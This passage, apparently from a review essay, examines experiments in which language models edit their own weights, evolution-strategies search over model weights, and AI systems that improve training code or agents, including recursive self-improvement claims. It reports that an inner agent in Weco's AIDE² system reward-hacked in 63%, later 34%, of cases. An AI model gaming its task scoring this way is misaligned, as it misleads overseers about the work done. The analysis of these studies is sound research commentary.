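| 2 | A measured direction subtracted five times over in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Forgetting bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The forgetting bias belongs to linear attention, which three quarters of Qwen's layers use. A linear-attention layer keeps a memory of fixed size and gradually forgets what it has read. At each token, a part of the layer called a head retains a share e^(−r) of its memory, with

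r = e^A · ln(1 + e^(x+b))

where x depends on the current token, and A and b are weights. Raising the bias b increases r, so the head forgets faster. Qwen's explanation for its best edit was that faster forgetting would keep long reasoning from getting stuck.

The edits in sessions 1 and 8 did equally well in the check, but one gained 0.5 points on held-out problems and the other gained 6.6. The check had a standard error of 1.2 points and used the shorter token limit. Even a direct measurement of an edit can therefore be only a rough guide to its effect under slightly different conditions, and the same would be true of a forecast made from the weights alone.

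All eight sessions started from the original weights and differed only in their random seeds, so later sessions did not build on the gains from earlier ones. Fan and colleagues present the sessions as a model that keeps improving, because each submitted edit beat the one before, but three results in random order would be in rising order one time in six. If the withdrawn sessions count as zero, the average gain was 1.4 points.

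Yao cites the five withdrawals as evidence that language models are brittle editors. That seems unfair, since Qwen's instructions were to submit nothing if no edit helped. But nobody ran the withdrawn edits on the held-out problems, so we don't know how many of them Qwen was right to reject.

### Smaller models of the same family

Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights failed at the same task. Nine in ten of the 2B model's code blocks failed. It never used a test run, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" to edit.

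The 4B model guessed at edits, such as adding random noise to its attention layers. In each of its 17 paired tests, the unedited model solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. It kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and vectors, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that cut its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

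Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The evidence for this is limited, because each smaller model had only one complete session of self-editing. With the same token limit as the others, the 27B model didn't improve itself either, although it did withdraw its edit. The models differed most clearly in how they used test results. All four could be wrong about what an edit would do, but only the largest reliably changed its approach when a test showed it was wrong.

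### Repairing a damaged copy

A natural weakness may have no single cause that an edit can remove, so Fan and colleagues also created a weakness with a single cause. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of a feed-forward output matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. The copy could then no longer solve any problems. They told Qwen only that some values were corrupted.

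Qwen first identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage, but its edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others it measured, so Qwen correctly identified the damaged matrix, in layer 30. But it also wrongly diagnosed widespread damage, and its final edit capped the weights in that matrix and 19 others at 15 times the median.

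On 200 held-out problems, the repair raised accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the named matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. When they applied only the changes to the other 19 matrices, the copy solved just one problem. Qwen had found the fault but failed to predict that its precautionary changes to the other matrices would lower accuracy by 22 points. Testing the parts of the edit separately would have revealed this, and the researchers asked for such tests in their instructions for the later eight sessions.

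The repair also helped with problems unlike the practice ones. Qwen had worked only with text, but the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, an undamaged Qwen did all the reasoning about a damaged copy, unlike the physician in their analogy, who falls ill and treats themself. Qwen found the fault using a ratio that any program can compute. Yao's rule-based procedure calculates the same ratio for every matrix without running the network, and caps the outliers. Across a range of faults, this procedure chose the right kind of repair 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools.

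### A small model in a fixed loop

The small model that Ling and colleagues studied had much less freedom. It saw a list of 318 weight matrices and vectors, picked one or two, and received statistics about them and up to 64 of their values. It then filled in a form specifying a block of weights, one of seven operations and a number. Software applied the edit to a copy of the model and tested the copy on two batches of practice questions. If the copy did well enough, it replaced the model, both for solving problems and for proposing the next edit.

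The best model raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%. Another went from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. Both results came from settings in which the researchers used separate validation questions to pick the best three of 12 runs. Runs chosen in advance better show typical results. Six such runs per benchmark, starting from the original model, gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

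The model's proposals show little sign of understanding. Of 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole matrix, which the instructions forbade. The loop kept 12% of the valid ones, or roughly 430 edits. The model never used the form's two operations for more structured changes, such as removing a direction.

Which layer the model edited depended on the order of the list. When the list was shuffled, 2.9% of valid edits fell in layer 0, close to that layer's 4.4% share of the entries. When the list followed the order of the layers, 62% of valid edits fell in layer 0. This preference appeared in the first proposal of each round, before the model had received the results of any edit in that round. Between 9% and 28% of the numbers in valid edits were copies of a statistic the model had just read.

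The model's explanations for its edits were no better. One contradicted the edit it came with, as described earlier, and another was only "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question.

Still, the model often found a useful place to edit. The 15 best models that used the ordered list had all changed the weights A in layer 0, which help set how fast that layer forgets. The one that reached 62.2% had subtracted 2 from A in every head there, which cuts the forgetting rate r to about a seventh. By contrast, the 27B model's best edit made 48 layers forget faster. One of the small model's later edits, on the way to 32.2% on MATH-500, also increased forgetting. It raised A in a single head from 2.7 to 8.7, which multiplies that head's forgetting rate by about 380. Changing that number and one other raised the score by 6.8 points.

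These edits involve different layers, heads and models, so they don't contradict one another. But anyone who concluded from one of them that faster forgetting fixes the problem, or that slower forgetting does, would have predicted the wrong sign for another.

### Comparing self-edits with random ones

Ling and colleagues compared self-editing with a random sampler, giving both the same number of valid edits per round. On GSM8K, the best result was 32.8% for random search and 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same budget and reached 13.6% with about 70% more edits to try. A second batch of self-editing runs did at least as well on MATH-500, with two models at 17.7% and 22.0%, so the advantage there is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

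This comparison used the shuffled list. The largest gains came from the ordered list, which the researchers designed after seeing the first results. They didn't run random search with the ordered list, so there is no evidence that the model's choices contributed to the score of 62.2%. A fair comparison would use a sampler that also favours layer 0. If random numbers written into the same weights did as well, the order of the list would explain most of the gain.

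Some of the 24 single random edits that scored above the noise may have done so by chance. To measure the noise, Ling and colleagues had the unedited model answer the same questions again about 45 times with new seeds, and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the changes in score. By definition, about 5% of edits that do nothing will score above this range, which for 352 edits is

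0.05 × 352 ≈ 18

If none of the edits had any effect, the count would typically vary by about four either way, so 24 is only weak evidence that any of them helped. The upper edge of the range is also uncertain, because only two or three of the 45 reruns lay above it. The evidence of harm is much stronger, because 78 edits fell below the range, where chance would again put about 18.

Ling and colleagues retested the top eight random edits on 512 more questions, then ran the best one on the full GSM8K test. That edit, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, scored 22.3%. The best random edit for MATH-500 scored 14.0%, twice the original score. Astra's simpler published edit, which sets 256 columns of one matrix to zero, did about as well as these random edits on both benchmarks.

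Random edits may have even more potential than this suggests. The sampler made 352 draws from 318 matrices and vectors, so it picked each one about once on average and had hardly any chance to try the layer 0 weights that produced the largest gains.

### Answers that never finish

Random changes can help because the models' main fault, looping, is easy to disrupt. The original 0.8B model loops so often that it leaves about 90% of its answers unfinished. Ling and colleagues found that almost every answer an edit corrected was one the original model had not finished.

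The 27B model finishes more often, but its gains come from the same source. Let f be the share of answers it finishes and c the share of finished answers that are correct. Since an unfinished answer counts as wrong, accuracy is f × c. The following percentages come from Fan and colleagues' results on the 490 held-out problems.

| Weights | Finished (f) | Accuracy | Correct among finished (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
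| Original | 66.4 | 57.2 | 86.1 |
| After the edit from session 2 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| After the edit from session 8 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

The last column hardly changes, so finishing more answers accounts for almost all of the gain. Anyone who knows that an edit will make the model finish ten percentage points more of its answers can therefore predict that accuracy will rise by about 8.6 points. But neither model could reliably predict which edits would lead to more finished answers.

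Other ways of breaking the loops also work. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested a change to the 0.8B model that only makes its choice of the next token more random, which raised its MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%. Both self-editing studies did not allow this shortcut. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), tiny edits found by gradient descent also stopped a small model's loops, and the core of one edit amounted to adding a constant vector to the hidden states.

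Another remedy is to leave the weights unchanged, abandon a looping answer and sample a new one. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) recommends this and argues that any weight edit should have to outperform it. An edit that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the model in that study lowered the success rate on new problems by 4.8 percentage points, although the uncertainty range included zero. Neither self-editing study compares its edits with resampling. An edit does have the advantage of requiring no extra computation per answer once someone has found it.

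### Why the two models behaved so differently

The 27B model seemed to experiment carefully, while the 0.8B model seemed to choose its edits at random. Size is one reason, but the set-ups also differed. The 27B model could reason at length before each action, analyse any matrix in Python, compare hidden states and choose its own tests. The 0.8B model had to propose edits without writing out any reasoning. It could see only the ends of a few of its answers and a small sample of weights, so it had no way to measure a direction in its hidden states.

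The instructions also gave the 27B model much of its method. They told it to look at unfinished answers first, find the components responsible and test edits at several strengths. Its tools included ready-made functions to compute the difference between two groups of hidden states and to remove a direction. Qwen chose the answers, layers and strengths itself. The smaller models in that study had the same help but couldn't use it.

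The 0.8B model raised its own GSM8K score fivefold, while the 2B model, with far better tools, did not improve. The 0.8B model probably succeeded because Ling and colleagues had automated the steps that the 2B model failed at. Their form ensured that every proposal was correctly formatted, and their software ran the tests and selected which edits to keep. A model in that loop only needs to propose varied edits, a few of which will work.

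The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of understanding. The 0.8B model gained about 50 points because it had left nine out of ten answers unfinished. The 27B model showed much more understanding but gained at most 6.6 points, because it had left only a third of its answers unfinished.

### When the edited model writes the next edit

Recursive self-improvement would require the edited model to become a better editor. This could happen in the loop run by Ling and colleagues, because each kept edit also changes the model that proposes the next one. However, the results were about the same on average when the original model wrote every edit. The best runs kept improving over more rounds, but ordinary ones stalled. In 12 longer runs on maths, the kept edits made no difference on average to accuracy on the validation questions.

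Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tried the same idea with the larger Qwen3.8-27B over five generations. In each generation, the current model wrote eight edits in separate sessions, and software tested them on 500 problems hidden from the model. If the best edit raised the score, it became part of the weights, and the edited model wrote the next eight edits. The score rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points in successive generations.

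On a held-out set of another 500 problems, the score rose less, from 76.30% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for this gain of 1.45 points. The held-out tests by Fan and colleagues, with almost as many problems and twice as many answers to each, had margins of about 1.5 points either way, so the gain could be noise. The experiment also can't show whether the edited models were better editors, because it has no comparison in which the original model writes all the edits.

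### Whether being the same model helped

Neither main study compares the model with an equally able outside editor. The accounts of the 27B model's sessions show no sign of privileged access. Everything it used to find its edits came through its tools: graded answers, recorded hidden states and numbers computed in Python. Another model could have been given the same information. For example, when Qwen wrote that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't stop, it was interpreting a report it had just read.

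Stronger outside models have done better than models editing themselves. Kundu had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the 0.8B model, and with 50 test runs Claude reached 58.1% on MATH-500 and 68.2% on GSM8K. The best self-edited models reached 32.2% and 62.2%. The 9B model destroyed its own ability to answer, whereas Astra, editing the same model for Hu and colleagues, rejected its maths edit. But these outside models are much more capable and had better tools, and Kundu also let Claude edit the output layer, which the self-editing models were not allowed to change. At these sizes, skill and tools clearly matter more than being the same model, though being the same model might still help a little.

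The version of the loop in which the original 0.8B model wrote every edit doesn't settle this either. No selected model differed from its starting point in more than 0.2% of its weights, so the original model was still nearly identical to the model it was editing.

A proper test would swap the roles, as *Looking Inward* did for self-prediction. Take two equally capable models, A and B, and let each edit both itself and the other with the same tools. If G(A, B) is the average held-out gain when A edits B, the advantage of editing oneself is

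½ · [G(A, A) + G(B, B) − G(A, B) − G(B, A)]

The test would cancel out differences in how well each model edits and how easy each is to improve. It would need many sessions because results vary widely. In the eight sessions with the 27B model, the gains had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If all four pairings varied similarly, detecting a one-point advantage would take about 25 sessions per pairing, or 100 in total.

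## How far search gets without understanding

On one maths benchmark, random edits improved the 0.8B model as much as its own edits did, because software kept the few that scored well. This kind of search now works surprisingly well, even on models with billions of weights. To show that forecasting the effects of weight changes is useful, researchers have to do better than search alone.

### Evolution strategies, step by step

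Evolution strategies are a family of search methods from the 1960s. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to apply them successfully to all the weights of large language models. Each round goes as follows:

1. A program makes N copies of the model and adds random noise to every weight. Copy i has the weights w + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of independent random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise.
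2. Each copy answers a batch of problems and gets a score Rᵢ.
3. The program converts each score into zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of the N copies.
4. It moves the original weights towards the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

With a step size α, the new weights are

w_new = w + (α/N) Σᵢ zᵢεᵢ

The program never computes a gradient or examines what any weight does. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work used 10,000 or more on networks with only millions of weights.

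They tested the method on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For comparison, they trained the same models with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
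|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model and used the same settings for every run of evolution strategies. All methods evaluated the same number of problems.

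That number can be very large. In a later experiment with 30 copies, 800 puzzles and 500 rounds, the copies wrote 12 million answers.

### Why it should be hopeless

A model with seven billion weights can change in seven billion independent directions. The score rises fastest along the gradient, but a random change of length 1 typically moves only about 1/84,000 along it. Averaging over more copies helps slowly. For the useful part of an update to be as large as the useless part, each round would need about seven billion copies. With 30 copies, the update moves about

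√(7 × 10⁹ / 30) ≈ 15,000

units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the gradient, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*.

They also found that for much of a training run, almost every copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. A search that kept only copies with better scores would have stopped there.

Random changes in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they do about the same amount of general damage. Suppose the original scores 50%, the noise lowers every copy's score by 8 points, and the slope of the score typically adds or subtracts another 2. The copies score around 42%, with the better ones at 44% and the worse ones at 40%. Subtracting the average removes the shared damage and leaves the differences caused by the slope.

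With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used, the update is also only about one eleventh as long as the changes the program tested. By their formulas, the update in this example would gain about 1 point from the slope. It would lose only 8/120 ≈ 0.07 points to damage, because damage grows with the square of the length.

Blind search keeps changes that have already scored well, whereas evolution strategies adopt an averaged update that nobody has tested yet. In effect, the program makes a first-order forecast, which requires no understanding of the network. It estimates the slope from scores instead of calculating it from gradients. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the update approaches the true gradient direction in high dimensions if the noise is small enough.

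When Dailey and colleagues moved the model only towards the best of the 30 copies, it still improved, but less than with the full average. With less noise, some copies did beat the original, but progress was also slower because small random jumps in the score hid the differences between copies.

### Few directions matter

All that irrelevant movement would ruin the model if the score curved downwards in most directions. The expected loss from it is

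(α²/2N) · tr Q

where tr Q adds up the downward curvature over all directions. Take α = 1, N = 30 and a curvature of 0.01 points per squared unit. If 1,000 directions curve this much and the rest are flat, the loss is 0.17 points. If all seven billion do, the formula gives a loss of more than a million points, so the model would be useless. What matters is the number of curved directions, not the number of weights.

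Other research suggests that this number is small. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite work in which fine-tuning succeeded within a small random subspace of the weights, and a study in which changing only 13 numbers taught a model maths tasks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies move the weights much further than GRPO, but don't necessarily make the model forget what it knew. The number of copies needed seems to fall as models get larger.

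Search is easy here partly because the models are already pretrained. Gan and Isola made random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that the share of changes that helped rose with model size. They then made up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best and combined their answers by vote. With equal training compute, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although it requires 50 answers per question. The method failed on a small GPT-2 model and achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining.

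Some of these gains come from fixing the format of answers. On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of one model's improvement came from problems it had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had previously got wrong. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar results without changing any weights. They added different fixed sets of random numbers to the model's token scores, selected the sets that worked best and took a vote among the resulting answers. This raised OLMo 3 7B from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes. Variety, selection and voting can therefore explain most of what Gan and Isola found. They can't explain the evolution strategies results on Countdown in the same way, because that method produces a single model that doesn't need a vote.

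### The loop repair as a linear program

If a search has a known structure, a fixed calculation can sometimes replace it. Astra's repair of the looping 0.8B model adds a multiple of the looping direction u to the hidden state. The multiple is v·h, where h lists the activations of a layer's neurons and v contains one number per neuron. Astra found u in about 15 minutes and spent most of its search on v. Barry noticed that choosing v is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

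minimise Σⱼ|vⱼ|

subject to v·h ≤ −δ on tokens where the model is looping, and −ε ≤ v·h ≤ ε on tokens where it is reasoning productively.

The first condition pushes looping text away from u by at least δ, and the second leaves productive text almost unchanged. No v satisfies every condition, so the program allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries makes most of them exactly zero, which also determines which neurons to edit. Barry kept eight neurons in each of two layers and solved the problem again for only those neurons. Each solution took about a minute.

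| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

For the last row, a simple repetition detector labelled the model's own text, and the direction came from the difference in average hidden states. Designing that edit required no language model, though Barry still used the two layers Astra had chosen.

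The linear program works, but not for the reason its conditions suggest. In *Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits*, Fischetti (2026) found that a version of this edit pushes productive text almost as hard as looping text (0.70 compared with 0.79 in one layer). Fischetti therefore replaced the linear program with a sort that picks the eight neurons whose activations vary least relative to their average. The model scored 67.0% on 1,000 maths problems with the sorted edit, compared with 67.4% with the linear program's edit. Nearly any way of applying a steady push along u seems to be enough.

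The direction u isn't the only one that works. One of the gradient-descent edits in *A Bias in Disguise* works in directions almost at right angles to Astra's. That edit changes 1,398 weights and took nine minutes to find. But a random direction barely helped in Astra's tests, raising accuracy from about 9% to 12.5%.

Barry and Fischetti could use such simple rules because others had already identified looping as the problem. Barry found the linear program by studying Astra's edit. The rules replace the slowest part of Astra's search, but neither rule would have revealed that looping was the problem.

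### Fixed rules for choosing a repair

Yao wrote rules for the diagnosis as well. Forward Weight-Space Programming chooses among several kinds of repair using thresholds set in advance:

1. It compares the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight and makes a similar comparison for rows. If one matrix stands out by more than a factor of four, it caps or rescales the outliers.
2. If the network still performs badly, it checks whether the network's final features vary more or less than they do on normal data, and rescales them if so.
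3. If someone has supplied examples with correct answers, it refits the last layer to them with a formula.
4. If someone has supplied paired examples of normal and faulty behaviour, it can remove a direction that separates them.

It tests each repair and undoes it if it doesn't help or does too much harm elsewhere.

Yao tried this on 18 damaged copies of the image model DINOv2, three for each of six kinds of fault. The rules chose the right repair in 15 cases, the language model Qwen3.8-27B in six, and random choice in one. The language model recognised outlier weights every time, but it missed faults caused by distorted images or deleted weights. It also missed the second step when two faults occurred together.

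Trying every repair also found the right one in 15 cases, so the rules were no more accurate, but it ran the network on 3.6 times as many examples as the rules did. Yao supplied both the faults and the repairs, which favours the rules, and accepts that stronger language models may still help with other problems. The rules failed on all three copies with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training.

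Keeping only repairs that help immediately can also mean rejecting useful ones. In another image network with both corrupted weights and distorted images, the distortion hid the benefit of repairing the weights. Under the rules, that repair would have been kept only after correcting for the distortion.

Still, rules about where to look worked far better than blind search. Yao compared them with MeZO, which changes all the weights along random directions and steps according to the change in score. On copies of DINOv2 with corrupted bits, MeZO used 1,536 evaluations of single examples and left accuracy at 6.1%, down from 6.7%. Capping the outliers raised accuracy to 72.7%. MeZO resembles evolution strategies, but its total budget here was far smaller than the 24,000 answers used for each update in the puzzle experiment.

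### What a forecast saves

Suppose that 2% of candidate edits help and that a test always identifies them correctly. Blind search then needs 1/0.02 = 50 tests per success on average. If a forecaster can produce a shortlist on which 20% of the edits help, the average falls to five.

The forecaster doesn't have to be very accurate. If 20 of 1,000 candidate edits help, a forecaster that shortlists 49% of those and 4% of the rest will pick about 10 helpful edits and 39 useless ones, so about 20% of its shortlist helps, as required. It misses half of the helpful edits and most of its picks are useless, but it still cuts the number of tests per helpful edit found by 90%.

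However, the forecaster has to examine about 102 candidates per success. The total cost is lower than that of blind search only if each forecast costs less than

(50 − 5)/102 ≈ 44%

of a test. Asking a large language model to study each edit may well cost more than running a small network on a few questions. It's also unclear whether current models are skilled enough, given how badly they did in WeightBench at judging whether an edit could work at all.

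Forecasts become more valuable when tests make mistakes. Suppose a test passes every helpful edit but also 5% of useless ones. Among 100 randomly chosen edits, about two helpful and five useless ones will pass, so only 29% of the edits that pass are helpful. Among 100 edits from the shortlist, 20 helpful and four useless ones will pass, which raises that share to 83%.

### False gains from picking the best

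Search also produces gains that don't exist. Suppose 100 edits do nothing useful, and each edited model answers 128 questions with a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/128) = 4.4 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the highest-scoring edit will appear to gain about 11 points. The table shows the expected false gain, in percentage points, for other numbers of edits and questions.

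| Useless edits tried | 128 questions | 512 questions | 2,048 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Halving the false gain takes four times as many questions, and getting it below one point for 100 edits would take almost 16,000 per edit. It takes much less computation to retest only the winner on new questions, where its expected gain is zero. Several of Astra's edits to the 9-billion-weight Qwen model lost their practice gains when retested this way.

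*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether random weight changes that help on one set of maths questions also help on others. In each of 18 models, the researchers tried 300 random changes and kept the 20 that scored best on the first set. On average, only a fifth of these still helped on held-out questions, and in six of the models none did. A change with no effect on ability would outscore the original model by luck nearly half the time, so unless the retest required a clear margin, many of the selected changes were probably harmful.

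### When scores are not enough

Search works better than forecasting when each test takes little compute and the score measures everything that matters. Countdown is close to ideal for search, because a program can check each answer immediately and running 30 copies in parallel is easy. Forecasts matter more when each test takes a lot of compute, as in a search over research ideas where each idea needs a new training run.

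Predictions of a weight change's effects matter most for effects that no test measures, because search can't reject a change for harm that doesn't affect the score. Gan and Isola scored random changes on seven tasks and found that the ones that most improved one task tended to make the model worse at others. A search that scored only maths would have kept the changes that most improved maths, without detecting any harm to other tasks.

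Search doesn't necessarily have worse side effects than gradient training. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for brief answers, GRPO, a gradient method, sometimes led it to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Evolution strategies, a search method, never did this, even without a penalty. But other side effects may not be as easy to notice as meaningless symbols.

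Small risks also add up over a long search. If each accepted change has an independent 5% chance of causing harm that the score doesn't register, the chance of at least one such harm after 20 accepted changes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

More questions of the same kind would make the measured gains more reliable but would not change this figure. To lower it, someone would have to predict the harm, or suspect it strongly enough to write a test for it.

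## AI systems that do machine learning research

Evolution strategies and weight edits change an existing network. Developers more often change the data, code and training settings used to make the next one, and AI systems now do a good deal of this work. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) counts both a model rewriting its own weights and a model improving the training process that produces its successor as recursive self-improvement. The second is more advanced, and a model can do it without knowing anything about its own weights.

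### A loop that never reads the weights

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. A language model proposes a change to the data, the code or the training recipe.
2. A program makes the change and runs the result.
3. An evaluator scores it.
4. The program keeps the change or discards it, and the next round begins.

Let c be the recipe, meaning the data, code and settings together, and let s be the random seed. Training turns them into weights:

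w = T(c, s)

To judge a new recipe c′, the system compares the score of T(c′, s) with the score of T(c, s). It has to score the weights, but no step requires inspecting them. The proposing model works from the recipe and the earlier scores, and an outside model could do the same with the same files. SEAL also follows this pattern, using the model's own study notes as the recipe.

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small program that does machine learning research. According to Bouchard's *Your AI Can Improve Itself*, it consists of one prompt and 630 lines of training code for a single processor. In two days, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training.

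That is a low success rate, but the changes weren't random. A random change to a program usually breaks it, unlike a small random change to a network's weights, which sometimes helps. The language model has to be able to pick out changes that are at least plausible, an ability it presumably learned from the code and papers in its training data.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a candidate solution to a problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the new versions. High scorers become the starting points for further changes.

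Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains and runs its own models. EA Crux Project's *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement* lists a 23% speed-up for routines used to train Gemini, a 32.5% speed-up for FlashAttention (a common program for computing attention), and savings of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

These contributions to AI development don't require predicting what a weight change will do. A faster routine should return the same numbers as the old one and leave the trained network's behaviour unchanged, so an evaluator only has to check the numbers and time the program.

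### The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a frozen language model, also relies on scores, but it can build on any agent in its archive, not just the best so far. In each round, Zhang and colleagues had it pick an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Keeping lower-scoring agents available was useful, because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents. A forecaster who could predict what those two changes would lead to would also have kept them, but the system did so without making such a prediction.

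Testing took up much of the effort. Each new agent first attempted ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it passed, and the most promising went on to 200. One full run took about two weeks.

The improvements also worked with models that have different weights. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested the original and improved agents with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of solved tasks rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, and with OpenAI's o3-mini it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The system had found changes that help language models write software in general, such as adding a tool that replaces a short passage instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

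### Is the improved system better at improving?

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving.

This is decent evidence of recursion, and better than any from the self-editing experiments, where the original model's edits worked about as well as its successors' edits. The difference makes sense because rewriting an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent with better programming tools should be better at it. Solving more school maths problems gives a model no obvious advantage in choosing which of its weights to change. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, did not change the researchers' rules for the archive and for picking parents.

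AIDE², from the start-up Weco, applies the idea to machine learning research. An inner agent runs experiments, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) dates the system's publication to 14 July 2026. In eight days and about 100 outer steps, the system produced versions that did better on benchmarks held out from the search than one engineers had tuned by hand for two years. The outer agent scored the inner agent's work on a measure the inner agent couldn't see. According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the inner agent went through seven versions, and its rate of reward hacking (scoring well by means the task doesn't permit) fell from 63% to 34%.

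The reduction in cheating is an encouraging side effect that nobody asked for, though 34% is still a lot. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) noted a week later that Weco had not released the code or data needed to repeat the experiment. Weco's claim is also narrower than the headlines. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, points out that the company claims only the first level of self-improvement and has not demonstrated the second or third. The results show an outer agent improving an inner one, but they don't show whether the improved agent would do better than the original in the outer role.

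*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a system that does change weights between rounds. Qwen3.6-27B searches for good ways to divide a task among several copies of itself, then fine-tunes on records of that work. After two cycles, its performance per token written was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as before on four benchmarks. Tang argues that the improved model is a better optimiser and evaluator for the next cycle. That may well be true, but higher scores after a second cycle could also come from more of the same training. Having the original model run the second cycle would distinguish these explanations.

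The evaluator can also limit improvement in any of these loops. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that in limited settings some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

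### What the checking costs

Searching by score requires a lot of scoring. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens several methods use to improve an agent, not counting the tokens used on the tasks themselves. This number is the "RSI tax". The agents were given two series of programming tasks, one task at a time, and the methods changed the agent's notes, skills or control code between tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed.

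For three elaborate methods, verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the overhead. This involved running old and new versions of the agent on earlier tasks to see which did better. Writing the changes accounted for very little. One method, EvoSkill, used 455 million tokens on proposals and extra attempts but fewer than five million on writing new skills.

The comparison also included a simple method in which the model revised a short note about its recent failures after every four tasks and used the new note without testing it. The table gives average accuracy and total tokens across two models and two series of tasks.

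| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Total tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens spent on verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Short note, never tested | 59.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1 | 2.55 | 48 |
| EvoSkill | 55.4 | 3.04 | 54 |
| RRSI | 55.0 | 2.73 | 61 |

Untested notes did at least as well as changes that took more than a billion tokens to find and check. Each series had only about 100 tasks, so a difference of a few points in accuracy could be luck, but luck can't explain the difference in tokens used.

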